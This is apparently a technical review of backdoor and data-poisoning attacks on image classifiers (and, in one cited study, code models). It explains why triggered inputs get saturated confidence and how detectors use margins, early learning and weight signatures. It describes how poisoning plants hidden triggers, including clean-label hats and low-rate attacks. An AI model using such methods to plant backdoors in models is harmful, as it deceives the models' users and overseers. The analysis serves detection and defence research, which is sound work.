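The derivation explains why the trigger has a large effect, but not why the classifier should be more confident about a triggered truck than about a clean one. Both have a guaranteed margin of 5, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.993 with only these two classes. The triggered truck's guaranteed margin is no larger because half of the trigger's effect cancels the evidence for "truck".

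The bird with the trigger has an unusually large guaranteed margin because the object and the trigger support the same label. If the attacker poisons images from every other class, the margin over each of those classes is guaranteed to be at least 15. This image is a permissible input as long as the trigger does not push any pixel out of range, so the maximum margin of the target class must be at least 15. Wang and colleagues' detector measures this maximum margin, and their argument fits it much better than it fits the confidence of an ordinary attack.

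Even for the maximum margin, the argument is incomplete. It compares lower limits, and a clean class with a guaranteed margin of 5 could have a true maximum of 30. The step from trucks to birds also assumes that the model is linear. Any network that fits both the clean truck and its poisoned copy must change the logit difference by at least 2τ on that truck. But a nonlinear network could respond to the trigger by setting the lead of "bird" to 5 regardless of the rest of the image, so a bird with the trigger would also have a margin of 5. The large maximum margins that Wang and colleagues observed are evidence that real networks behave at least partly like the linear model.

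The comparison also depends on how the trucks' margins vary. In a linear model, the trigger adds the same amount to every image, so it must be strong enough for the most recognisable truck among the poisoned images. If that truck leads "bird" by 15, the trigger has to add at least 20 to put "bird" ahead by 5. Adding 20 to a more typical truck with a lead of 6 puts "bird" ahead by 14, so most triggered trucks would have larger margins than most clean ones. If the clean leads are instead spread evenly between 5 and 15, the triggered margins cover the same range and are no larger overall.

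### From training images to new ones

The derivation covers only training images. At test time the images are new, and the trigger's uniformity could then affect the network's confidence. A new truck differs from the trucks in the training set, so the network will often recognise it less clearly, but the trigger square is the same as it was in training.

Suppose that "truck" leads "bird" by only 2 on a new photograph, instead of the 5 that training guaranteed. With only those two classes, the confidence on the clean photograph is 0.88. In the linear model, the trigger still adds 10, so "bird" leads by 8 on the triggered photograph, with a confidence of 0.9997. The weak evidence for "truck" lowers confidence on the clean photograph and raises it on the triggered one. If the trigger worked as a switch instead, "bird" would still lead by 5 on the triggered photograph, more than the lead of 2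 on the clean one.

This fills the gap in the linear argument, provided the network recognises the trigger more reliably than it recognises new objects. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it usually does. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with five kinds of trigger, using either one source class or all nine. The ten resulting sets of classifiers had average accuracies between 91.1% and 91.8% on clean test images. Average ASR was about 91% for a one-pixel trigger and between 96.4% and 99.9% for the other four. The explanation also fits the small difference *Confidence Matters* reported between poisoned and clean training images, since the network had trained on both.

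These results, however, are success rates, not margins. A more direct test would compare the margins of clean and triggered images in the training set with their margins in the test set. If the explanation is right, the margins should shrink much more for clean images than for triggered ones.

### The strongest feature in the data

Instead of asking what makes a trigger special, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, treat it as one feature among many and measure how strongly each feature affects the network. A feature in their sense is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the average margin, for the label in the dataset, on images with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other images with it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

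s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Researchers added a trigger, a small red square, to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied between networks. As that number increased, the margin on triggered images that the network had not trained on rose steadily, while the margin on clean images stayed the same.

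This experiment measures margins directly on images outside the training set, so it supports the idea that the trigger carries over well to new images. Each additional poisoned image of a truck or frog makes the network more certain about other images with the square.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is stronger than any other feature shared by equally many images in a poisoned dataset. Part of their argument is that a successful attack uses few examples to raise the margin on triggered images from low to high, so the average gain per example must be large. This shows that the trigger is strong but not that every natural feature is weaker, so they tested the claim in eight CIFAR-10 experiments with dirty-label and clean-label attacks.

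In seven of the eight attacks, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned training images from clean ones almost perfectly. Khaddaj and colleagues measured this by how often a random poisoned image ranked above a random clean one, and the seven scores were between 97% and 99.9%. The exception was a dirty-label attack with a 5% poisoning rate, where the score was only 60.9%. With so many poisoned images, the margin had stopped rising, and the estimated strength was close to zero. When they trained on random samples of 30% of the data instead of 50%, the margin rose again and the score increased to 99.3%.

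The exception arises because strength in this sense is a rate of change, so a trigger can have a strength of zero when the network has already learned it fully. A trigger can also be the strongest feature in the data and still not outweigh the object in most images. In one of the clean-label experiments, with a poisoning rate of 1.5%, the trigger passed the test with a score of 99.9%, yet the network still classified 75.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with 86.9% of clean ones.

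### Natural features that work as triggers

In the same paper, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures. Every label was still correct, and a cat in a hat is not obviously suspicious. Adding a hat to photographs of other things then pushed the trained network's predictions towards "cat".

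An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to photographs of other objects can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label them "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The tennis ball result fits the uniformity explanation, because a tennis ball looks much the same in every photograph.

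Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has trouble when the features of a natural class hardly vary, because such a class can contain an "intrinsic" backdoor that is very hard to distinguish from a planted one. They add that very unequal class sizes in the training set may also produce an unusually large margin and a false alarm.

*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found similar effects in models that process computer code. It reconstructed triggers for models trained on clean data. Removing the token most strongly associated with a label weakened these triggers much more than removing other tokens did. The paper attributes such natural backdoors to shortcut learning from biased data.

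The attacker's intentions therefore do not explain why a trigger dominates an image. The attacker supplies a feature that is simple, uniform and consistently labelled, and some natural features have the same properties.

### How training builds a trigger detector

These accounts describe what makes a feature easy to learn, but do little to explain how the network's response grows with the number of poisoned images and the visibility of the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this relationship for a model simple enough to solve exactly.

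Their data consist of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each class is a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution around its own centre. The attacker takes a share π of the +1 class, moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction v, and relabels them −1. The two classes are equally large, so this poisons π/2 of the whole training set. Seddik and Seddik compare two models:

Linear model: f(x) = w · x + c

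Quadratic neuron: f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

Both predict the sign of f. The quadratic neuron adds a term that squares how far the input lies along a direction u. In a trained network, u would correspond to a learned feature, much like the trigger filters that Gu and colleagues found. Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger, relative to the normal variation in the data.

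The trigger's whitened strength, A, is the distance the trigger moves a point divided by the spread of the data within a class. If the spread differs between directions, the data are first rescaled to make it equal. A trigger with A = 5 moves a point by five standard deviations.

In the linear model, poisoning tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πA. A triggered test point lies a distance A along that direction, so the trigger changes the output by an amount proportional to

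πA × A = πA²

In the quadratic neuron, poisoning creates a curvature β proportional to πA², and is zero without poisoning. The neuron multiplies β by the square of the distance along u, which is about A² for a triggered point. The trigger's contribution to the output is then proportional to

πA² × A² = πA⁴

Doubling the trigger's strength therefore makes its effect four times as large in the linear model and sixteen times as large in the quadratic neuron.

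The ASR follows a similar pattern. Let S be the distance from the centre of a class to the boundary, again in standard deviations, and φ the height of the standard bell curve. For a small poisoned share and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the part of the gain in ASR that depends on the trigger is

Linear model: πφ(S) × (1 + 2S²)/(2S) × A²

Quadratic neuron: πφ(S) × (1 + 2S²)/(4S) × A²(A² + 2)

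Dividing the second by the first gives (A² + 2)/2. The quadratic neuron's advantage is 1.5 at A = 1, 13.5 at A = 5 and 51 at A = 10. Both models also gain a small, equal amount from the relabelling, which lowers the ratio slightly. With S = 1.5 and A = 5, the quadratic neuron's total gain is about 12.9 times the other model's.

An attacker can poison fewer images by using a more visible trigger. To keep the same attack success rate with a hundredth of the poisoned share, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the quadratic neuron. The attack does not noticeably change clean accuracy in either model when the poisoned share is small.

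This choice of u is the most favourable one for the quadratic neuron, so Seddik and Seddik also trained u along with the other parameters. With 10% of the source class poisoned, the learned direction had 95% of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16. Ordinary training therefore finds a direction that detects the trigger, though not always the best one. If u stays fixed at a random direction, its overlap with the trigger is close to zero when the data have many dimensions, and the neuron barely detects the trigger.

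One large reported difference comes from classifying threes and eights in MNIST. With 1% of the source class poisoned and α = 1, ASR was 0.97 with the quadratic neuron and 0.15 with the linear model. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the trigger detector, because clean accuracy, which the theory predicts should be the same for both models, also differed, at 0.97 and 0.85. On synthetic data that matched the theory's assumptions, both models had an ASR of 0.08 at the same poisoning rate and α. The quadratic neuron had a higher ASR only with stronger triggers, reaching 0.70 against 0.33 at α = 5.

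Seddik and Seddik's model does not explain saturated confidence, because they train it with squared loss, ½(f − y)², which pulls every output towards its label. On a triggered point, an output of −1 has zero loss, while −3 has a loss of 2 despite being further on the attacker's side of the boundary. As the trigger becomes very strong, the curvature β shrinks in proportion to 1/A², and the average output on triggered points approaches exactly −1. Under cross-entropy, −3 would always have a lower loss than −1. The model shows how a small share of poisoned data can produce a powerful trigger detector, but its training objective penalises the growth in the margin that leads to saturation under softmax.

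## Why triggers are learned early, and whether that causes saturation

Networks usually fit poisoned images very early in training, while they still get many clean images wrong. This may also help explain saturation, because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow, and the images a network fits first have the most time to build large margins. How much of the saturation this explains depends on how consistently the network fits poisoned images first, and on how much fitting an image earlier still increases its margin by the end of training.

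### The loss falls first on poisoned images

The best-known measurements come from Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the whole training set, and trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1, for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). They plotted the average cross-entropy loss separately for poisoned and clean images.

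In all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images during the first few epochs. In six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs. These six included the BadNets patch, a blended noise pattern, the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, and an attack that varies its trigger from image to image. The three slower ones were Barni's sine wave and two attacks designed around the network's internal features. With the BadNets patch, the loss on poisoned images fell faster as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5% to 10%.

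Li and colleagues conclude that the loss falls faster for stronger attacks, but their success rates support this only weakly. The three attacks whose loss fell more slowly had the three lowest success rates, but only one of them, at 88.5%, was clearly weaker. The other two reached 99.1% and 99.5%, compared with 99.8% to 100% for the six faster attacks.

The clean-label results also call for some caution, because the trigger may have perfectly predicted the target class in the training data. Ten percent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images, the size of an entire class. If the clean-label attacks poisoned that many, every training image of the target class carried the trigger.

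Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, used the same network, dataset and poisoning rate but tracked training accuracy instead of loss. Accuracy rose sooner on poisoned images than on clean ones for both the BadNets patch and the sine wave. They also tested networks after only ten epochs. Across five attacks, ASR already averaged 99.9%, while accuracy on clean images averaged 73.7%. Fully trained networks with the same attacks averaged about 89% on clean images, so the networks had learned the backdoor almost completely while their clean accuracy was still about 15 percentage points below its final level.

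A larger network gave a similar result. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, attached a second, shallow classifier to the early layers of a ResNet-34 and ranked the training images by how quickly their loss fell. In one attack on CIFAR-10, nearly 98% of the images flagged as poisoned after two epochs really were poisoned. The method took nearly ten epochs to select clean images with comparable reliability. This is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because shallow layers favour simple features and, after a short warm-up, the second classifier trains only on images already suspected of being poisoned.

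Defenders commonly use the early learning of triggers to filter training data, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several such methods.

### How long the lead lasts

A low loss on an image means high confidence in its training label. If poisoned images kept their early lead, they would make up most of the lowest-loss images later in training.

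Li and colleagues checked this for the BadNets patch by counting the poisoned images among the 1% of training images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training. In a random sample of the training images, 10% would be expected to be poisoned.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of the lowest-loss 1% |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% |
| Traffic signs | 89% |
| ImageNet subset | 21% |

On CIFAR-10, only about 130 of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned, though a poisoned image was about three times as likely as a clean one to be in that group. Poisoned images had mostly lost their lead over clean ones on two of the three datasets. To preserve the lead, Li and colleagues had to change the training to push an image's loss back up whenever it fell below 0.5. Most clean images then stayed near 0.5 while the poisoned ones fell below it, and the 1% of images with the lowest loss were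 all poisoned on all three datasets.

They also tried to find poisoned images by looking for high-confidence predictions from networks trained with softened labels. This worked poorly against several attacks, and they attribute the poor results to clean and poisoned images having similar confidence distributions.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also reports that networks generally learn poisoned images more easily than clean ones, but that some clean images reach a similar loss by the end of training, so no fixed loss threshold separates the two groups.

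Ying and Wu had more success with confidence, but they measured it after only ten epochs and with a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times smaller. They ranked images by the entropy of their predictions and treated the 1% with the lowest entropy as poisoned. This method was more accurate than ranking by loss.

These results suggest that early in training, networks are clearly more confident about poisoned images than about clean ones, and that the difference then shrinks. This fits the small confidence gap that *Confidence Matters* reports between poisoned and clean training images.

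### Why the poisoned images pull together

The usual explanation for the early lead concerns gradients. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of the change that each training image calls for in each weight. In the last layer, an image labelled "bird" changes the weights of the "bird" logit in proportion to

(1 − p) h

where p is the current probability of "bird" and h is the list of feature values that the earlier layers compute for that image.

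Suppose h is the sum of one part from the object and one from the trigger. The trigger's part is nearly the same in every poisoned image, so over n images it adds up to about n times its size in one image. The object's part differs between trucks, frogs and ships. If these differences were random, their sum would grow only with the square root of n. A training step on 128 images at a 10% poisoning rate includes about 13 poisoned images, so the trigger's part would grow about 13-fold and the objects' part only about 3.6-fold.

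In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues measured this agreement with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For a single weight, let g be the gradient from one image. The ratio is

r = (mean of g)² / (variance of g)

with the mean and variance taken over a set of images. If four images give gradients of 3, 3, 5 and 5, the mean is 4, the variance is 1 and the ratio is 16. If they give −3, 5, −1 and 3, the mean is 1, the variance is 10 and the ratio is 0.1. In the second case the images mostly cancel each other out.

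Wu and colleagues averaged the ratio over all the weights of a PreAct-ResNet18 as it trained on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger. The ratio was much larger for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and blending strength they tried, especially in the early epochs. The gradients from poisoned images were also much larger. Both differences remained when only 0.1% of the training set was poisoned, but there were too few poisoned images to dominate the updates.

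These measurements cover only one kind of trigger. The poisoned images also share both a pattern and a label, while the clean images are spread over ten labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the shared label. Comparing the poisoned images with clean images of a single class would show how much of the agreement comes from the trigger itself.

Attacks with several target classes provide a partial test. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) found that the loss on poisoned images drops rapidly only when they all share one target class. The effect faded as the number of target classes rose, and with ten, the loss was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. Ying and Wu also report that their method hardly works against such attacks, because the difference in learning speed does not appear. A shared target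 class therefore seems essential for the rapid drop in loss. But with ten target classes, the trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the network also has a harder rule to learn, and the result does not isolate the effect of conflicting gradients.

The agreement also does not last. An earlier version of *BackdoorBench*, from January 2024, reports that stronger triggers and higher poisoning rates went with smaller gradients and smaller ratios on poisoned images, and suggests that the network had already learned these images. The factor 1 − p shrinks as the network becomes more confident, which makes the gradients smaller.

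### When poisoned images do not come first

*BackdoorBench* also plots the loss for BadNets, blended and sine-wave attacks at various poisoning rates and trigger strengths. In most cases, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In some BadNets runs, however, it fell no faster or more slowly on poisoned images, yet the trained networks still had a high ASR.

Wu and colleagues think the cause is data augmentation, the random changes that many training procedures make to images each time the network sees them. These changes can damage or remove a small patch in a corner. One common augmentation adds a four-pixel border around each 32×32 image and then cuts out a random 32×32 window. A 3×3 patch in the very corner stays intact in about 31% of the possible windows and disappears completely in about 40%.

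When the patch disappears, the training example is an ordinary truck labelled "bird". This keeps the average loss high even if the network has already learned the trigger. Suppose the loss is 0.01 when any of the patch is visible and 3 when none of it is. If the patch is missing from about 40% of the examples, the average loss is about 1.2, which looks like slow learning. The attack success rate can still be high because the patch is always intact at test time.

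This explanation fits the results of Li and colleagues, who measured their loss curves without augmentation and found that the loss on BadNets images was almost zero after two epochs. But they also used a different network, and Wu and colleagues did not report the same runs without augmentation. It is therefore unclear whether the networks in these runs learned the trigger late, or learned it early without this showing in the average loss.

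Augmentation may not explain another exception. Wu and colleagues applied the filtering method from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* to the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues. All 500 images it isolated were poisoned when 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set was poisoned, but all 500 were clean when 5% was poisoned. In this attack the object already supports the label, so the trigger images start with less of an advantage.

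*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, which proposes trapping the backdoor in a shallow branch of the network, found a similar pattern at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. The branch learned the backdoor faster at higher rates. With weak attacks, it also learned some of the easy ordinary features.

A backdoor can therefore succeed without a visible early drop in the loss. The exceptions are less informative about saturation, because Wu and colleagues report how often triggered test images were classified as the target class but not with what probability. If those probabilities were as close to one as in other attacks, and the network really did learn the trigger late, early learning could not have caused them.

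### Margins keep growing after the label is right

Learning the trigger early can affect saturation only if the margin keeps growing after the network has fitted an image, as it does under cross-entropy. With two classes, the slope of the loss at margin m is −1/(1 + e^m), which is close to −e^(−m) once the margin is a few units. The push towards a larger margin therefore weakens exponentially as the margin grows, but never stops.

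Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the growth is for a linear classifier. They assume that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size then gives, after t steps,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates. Apart from this bounded remainder, the margin on each training example grows at least as fast as ln t, and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. A similar result holds for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

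The theorem holds for any starting weights, which affect only ρ. The training data alone determine ŵ, so in this linear setting, the order in which the classifier learns its examples doesn't affect how fast their margins grow in the long run.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 4,000 epochs and tracked the norm (overall size) of the last layer's weights.

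| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training error | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 0.0001 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 |

The weights were still growing between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when the network already classified every training image correctly. They grew roughly logarithmically, by about 2.2 on average with each doubling of the training time. A loss of 0.00003 corresponds to a confidence of 0.99997, so a network with no backdoor can become saturated on its training images if it trains long enough.

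### What a head start is worth

A simple equation shows how much the starting time matters. Consider a group of images that share one pattern, such as all the images with the square, and let m be their common margin. Using the approximate slope from above,

dm/dt = c e^(−m)

The constant c sets how far one training step moves the margin for a given push. It is larger when the group has more images, when their gradients agree more closely, when the pattern is stronger, or when the learning rate is higher. Multiplying both sides by e^m and integrating from a margin of zero gives

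m = ln(1 + ct)

This is the same logarithmic growth as in the theorem. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) restates the theorem for infinitely small steps, as in this equation. If the network starts to learn the pattern only at step s of a run with T steps, T − s replaces t.

| Length of run | Learning starts at step | c | Final margin | Confidence with two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
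| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 9.20 | 0.99990 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 9.11 | 0.99989 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 11.50 | 0.99999 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 6.80 | 0.9989 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1 | 4.62 | 0.990 |

In the long run, starting at step 100 instead of step 1,000 adds only about 0.1 to the margin, while making c ten times as large adds about 2.3. Starting early matters much more when training is short. If training ends at step 1,000, starting at step 100 instead of step 900 adds about 2.2, because starting at step 900 leaves only 100 steps.

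The constant c also determines how quickly the loss falls. Reaching a margin of 5 takes about 147 steps when c is 1 and about 15 when c is 10. A strong, consistent gradient therefore makes the network learn the trigger early and gives it a larger final margin, so early learning and a large margin would occur together even if neither caused the other. In long training, early learning is better understood as a sign of such a gradient than as an independent cause of saturation.

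The short run is closer to *DLP*, where Ying and Wu stopped training after ten epochs, when the network had learned the backdoor but not yet the ordinary task. At that point, how long ago an image was first fitted can explain a real difference in confidence.

### What this conclusion assumes

In the equation, c is constant, but most training schedules lower the learning rate over time. Li and colleagues divided it by ten at epoch 20 and again at epoch 70, so the last 80 of their 100 epochs contributed as much as 5.3 epochs at the initial rate. Under this schedule, fitting an image at epoch 2 instead of epoch 15 adds about 0.8 to its final margin, compared with 0.14 at a constant learning rate. Even a difference of 0.8 barely changes a confidence that is already saturated.

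Weight decay has the opposite effect. This common technique, which Li and colleagues also used, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If it removes 0.01% of the margin per step, the equation becomes

dm/dt = c e^(−m) − 0.0001m

The margin now stops growing when the two terms are equal, at about 7.2 for c = 1 and 9.3 for c = 10, so a larger c still gives a larger final margin. Starting to learn earlier no longer does, as long as a later start leaves enough time to reach the same value.

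The labels must also be consistent. If only some triggered examples are relabelled, the margin has a finite optimum, and longer training cannot push it past that point unless the network memorises the exceptions.

The equation also gives every group the same long-run growth rate, which the theorem does not. In the linear argument by Wang and colleagues, a bird with the trigger had at least three times the guaranteed margin of a clean bird. The same argument applies to ŵ, with the guaranteed margin set to 1. The lead of "bird" over "truck" therefore grows at least as fast as 3 ln t on a bird with the trigger, but is only guaranteed to grow as fast as ln t on a clean bird. The difference between these guarantees widens as training continues and does not depend on which images the classifier learned first.

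The most doubtful assumption is that the network learns each pattern separately. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to deep networks only in special cases, such as when the features entering the last layer have stopped changing. A network that learns the trigger in its first two epochs may build its later features around it, so early learning could have lasting effects that the equation leaves out. An experiment could test this by adding the same poisoned images at the start of training in one run and halfway through in another, then comparing the margins on triggered test images once both runs have levelled off.

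## How the trigger inflates activations and logits

A network's margin on a triggered image comes from its activations, the numbers its neurons output. In many backdoored networks, some neurons have far larger activations on triggered images than on clean ones. The last layer turns these large activations into a high logit for the target class and lower logits for the other classes, and softmax turns the difference into a target-class probability close to one.

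### From one neuron to a saturated prediction

Most image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces a neuron's negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Its output has no upper limit, unlike that of older functions such as the sigmoid, which never exceeds one. Many networks also rescale activations between layers (batch normalisation), but at test time they use constants stored during training, so an unusually large activation stays unusually large.

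The last layer computes the logit of class c as

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

where h is the list of activations from the layer before, w_c holds one weight per activation, and the bias b_c is a constant that does not depend on the image.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 on ordinary photographs and 12 on photographs with the square. Its weight is 0.8 for "bird" and −0.3 for "truck". The extra 10 adds 8 to the "bird" logit and subtracts 3 from the "truck" logit, which changes the difference by 11. If "truck" led by 5 on the clean photograph, "bird" now leads by 6, with a confidence of 0.998 if only these two classes matter. If the activation had risen by 20, "bird" would lead by 17 and the confidence would be 0.99999996. Doubling the increase in activation therefore raises the confidence by only about 0.002.

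Wang, Miller and Kesidis argue in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) that unbounded ReLUs particularly help a trigger override the features of the source class, because they let large signals pass through the network. This is plausible, but they did not train comparison networks with bounded activations, which might reach the same margins through larger weights.

### Boosting and suppression

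In their paper on the maximum margin, Wang and colleagues call the rise in the target class's logit "boosting" and the fall in all the other logits "suppression". In an appendix, they compare a clean CIFAR-10 classifier with one that has a single-pixel backdoor trigger and the target class "deer". For each network, they searched for an input that made the "deer" logit as large as possible, without trying to lower the others. The backdoor boosted the "deer" logit, and the backdoored network's other nine logits were well below the clean network's.

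They consider suppression more important because boosting alone may be too small for a detector to notice. But the comparison covers only one pair of networks and uses inputs found by a search, so it does not show how much each effect contributes on triggered photographs.

Raising the "bird" logit by 3 gives exactly the same probabilities as lowering the other nine logits by 3, so telling the two apart requires the logits themselves, not just the confidence.

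Cross-entropy causes some of the suppression of the other classes' logits. The loss pushes the training label's logit up by 1 − p and every other logit down by that class's probability, so the pushes add up to zero. If a poisoned truck labeled "bird" gets 0.98 for "truck" and 0.01 for "bird", the pushes are −0.98 on "truck", +0.99 on "bird" and −0.01 on the remaining classes together. Each class's last-layer weights change in proportion to its push times the same activations, so under plain gradient descent the sum of the ten classes' weights never changes. If that sum and the sum of the biases are both zero, the logits of every image add up to zero, and a "bird" logit of 18 means that the other nine average −2.

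In this idealised case, boosting accounts for nine tenths of the gap between the target logit and the average rival logit. This does not quite contradict Wang and colleagues, because the margin depends on the highest rival logit, which may fall by much more than the average. They also trained their CIFAR-10 networks with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, so the sum is not strictly constant.

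A high target logit may not produce a confident prediction if the other logits are not suppressed. In a clean classifier for 200 kinds of object, Wang and colleagues maximised the logit for "plunger" and found that the logit for "drumstick" became similarly large. The margin between the two logits stayed small because the objects look alike.

### The length of the logit vector

The ten logits of an image can also be treated as an arrow in ten dimensions. *CUBA* splits this vector into a length and a direction:

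z = ‖z‖ ẑ, with ‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀²)

The direction ẑ determines which class has the largest logit, and for a given direction, the length determines the confidence. The table shows two successive doublings of the length, starting from logits of 4 for "bird", 2 for "truck" and zero for the other eight classes.

| "Bird" logit | "Truck" logit | Length | Margin of "bird" | Confidence in "bird" |
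|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 4 | 8.9 | 4 | 0.979 |
| 16 | 8 | 17.9 | 8 | 0.9997 |

*CUBA* attributes overconfidence on triggered images to the logit vector growing longer throughout training, and its proposed attack normalises the logits to prevent this.

However, length is an unreliable measure. Adding 10 to every logit in the first row raises the length from 4.5 to 33.8 but leaves the confidence at 0.78, so lengths are comparable only after subtracting each image's average logit. The trigger also has to change the vector's direction to move a truck photograph from "truck" to "bird", because greater length alone can't explain the misclassification. The greater length then explains how confident the classifier becomes in the wrong answer.

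### Measured activations

In an early study, *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) used a small square as the trigger for a backdoor in AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on German traffic signs. They compared the activations of the 128 neurons in the last convolutional layer on images with and without the square, using three norms, or measures of overall size. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute activations, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute activation.

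Adding the trigger raised the highest value of each norm across the images, with the largest rise in the ℓ∞ norm. This pattern suggests that the response is concentrated in a few neurons. If 128 neurons all have an activation of 1 and one of them jumps to 20, the ℓ1 norm rises by 15%, the ℓ2 norm roughly doubles, and the ℓ∞ norm becomes 20 times as large. If all 128 activations doubled instead, each norm would double.

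Xu and colleagues then removed the neurons with the highest activations. The attack still worked well at their first threshold of about 32, the largest activation they had seen on clean images. With a threshold of 7, ASR fell from 81.6% to 48.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.9% to 95.2%. The strongest neurons therefore carried part of the backdoor, but the attack weakened only when the threshold was far below the largest activation on clean images.

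A trigger can also shift a whole layer in a consistent direction. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) compared the same CIFAR-10 images with and without a BadNets patch. The patch clearly shifted the activations of a neuron just before the last layer in a backdoored ResNet-18, but hardly moved them in a clean one. Both networks received the same pixels, so the shift comes from the poisoned training.

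A trigger can produce large negative activations as well as large positive ones if the activation function passes negative values. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, replaced every ReLU in a ResNet-18 with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. The BadNets patch then produced unusually large activations in both directions.

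### Changes in the last layer's weights

The logit of the target class can also rise because its weights or bias grow. *Trojan Signatures* is a common name for this trace in the weights, after Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*. Their explanation uses the general form of the last-layer update (1 − p)h, which covers every class c and not only the image's own label:

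change in w_c = η (y_c − p_c) h

Here η is the learning rate, p_c is the probability of class c, and y_c is one for the image's label and zero for other classes. After a ReLU, no activation in h is negative. An update on an image therefore never lowers a weight of the image's label and never raises a weight of any other class.

In a clean training set, only images of birds raise the weights for "bird". In a dirty-label attack, poisoned images of trucks, frogs and ships labelled "bird" raise them too, because these images carry the features of their source classes as well as the trigger. Fields and colleagues therefore expect the target class to have a higher average weight than the others. Clean images of trucks still lower the "bird" weights, but only in proportion to the probability of "bird" that the network assigns to them, which is small once it recognises trucks.

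To test this, they calculated the average last-layer weight for each class and measured how far the highest average stood apart:

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

If the highest average is 0.05 and the others lie between −0.02 and 0.01, Q is 0.57. They computed Q for a public collection of 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks. For triggers made of solid-coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The signal was less distinct for filters that changed the whole image. For both kinds of trigger, Q tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned a larger share of the whole training set, with correlations of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters.

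Poisoning also makes the target class larger, and a network may favour a common class for that reason alone, so Fields and colleagues attacked traffic-sign classes of very different sizes. The target class stood out even when it had only 210 training images of its own, compared with 2,250 for a class that did not stand out.

Later work found the signal much less dependable. In May 2026, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examined last-layer weights and biases across 12 network designs and many attacks. They write the activations on a triggered image as h + δ, where h comes from the clean image and δ is the change due to the trigger. The lead of target class t over another class j is then

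(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j)

For a truck image containing the trigger, the first term favours "truck". The network can overcome this with a large δ, with weights that match δ closely, or with a higher bias for the target class. Training can combine these, so the average weight of the target class may not rise.

In their CIFAR-10 examples with a blended trigger, a ResNet-18 had the largest bias for the target class but no unusual average weight, while a GoogLeNet had the largest average weight for that class. With a trigger that coarsens the image's colours, a PreAct-ResNet18 showed no noticeable increase in either, but its target class had more strongly negative weights.

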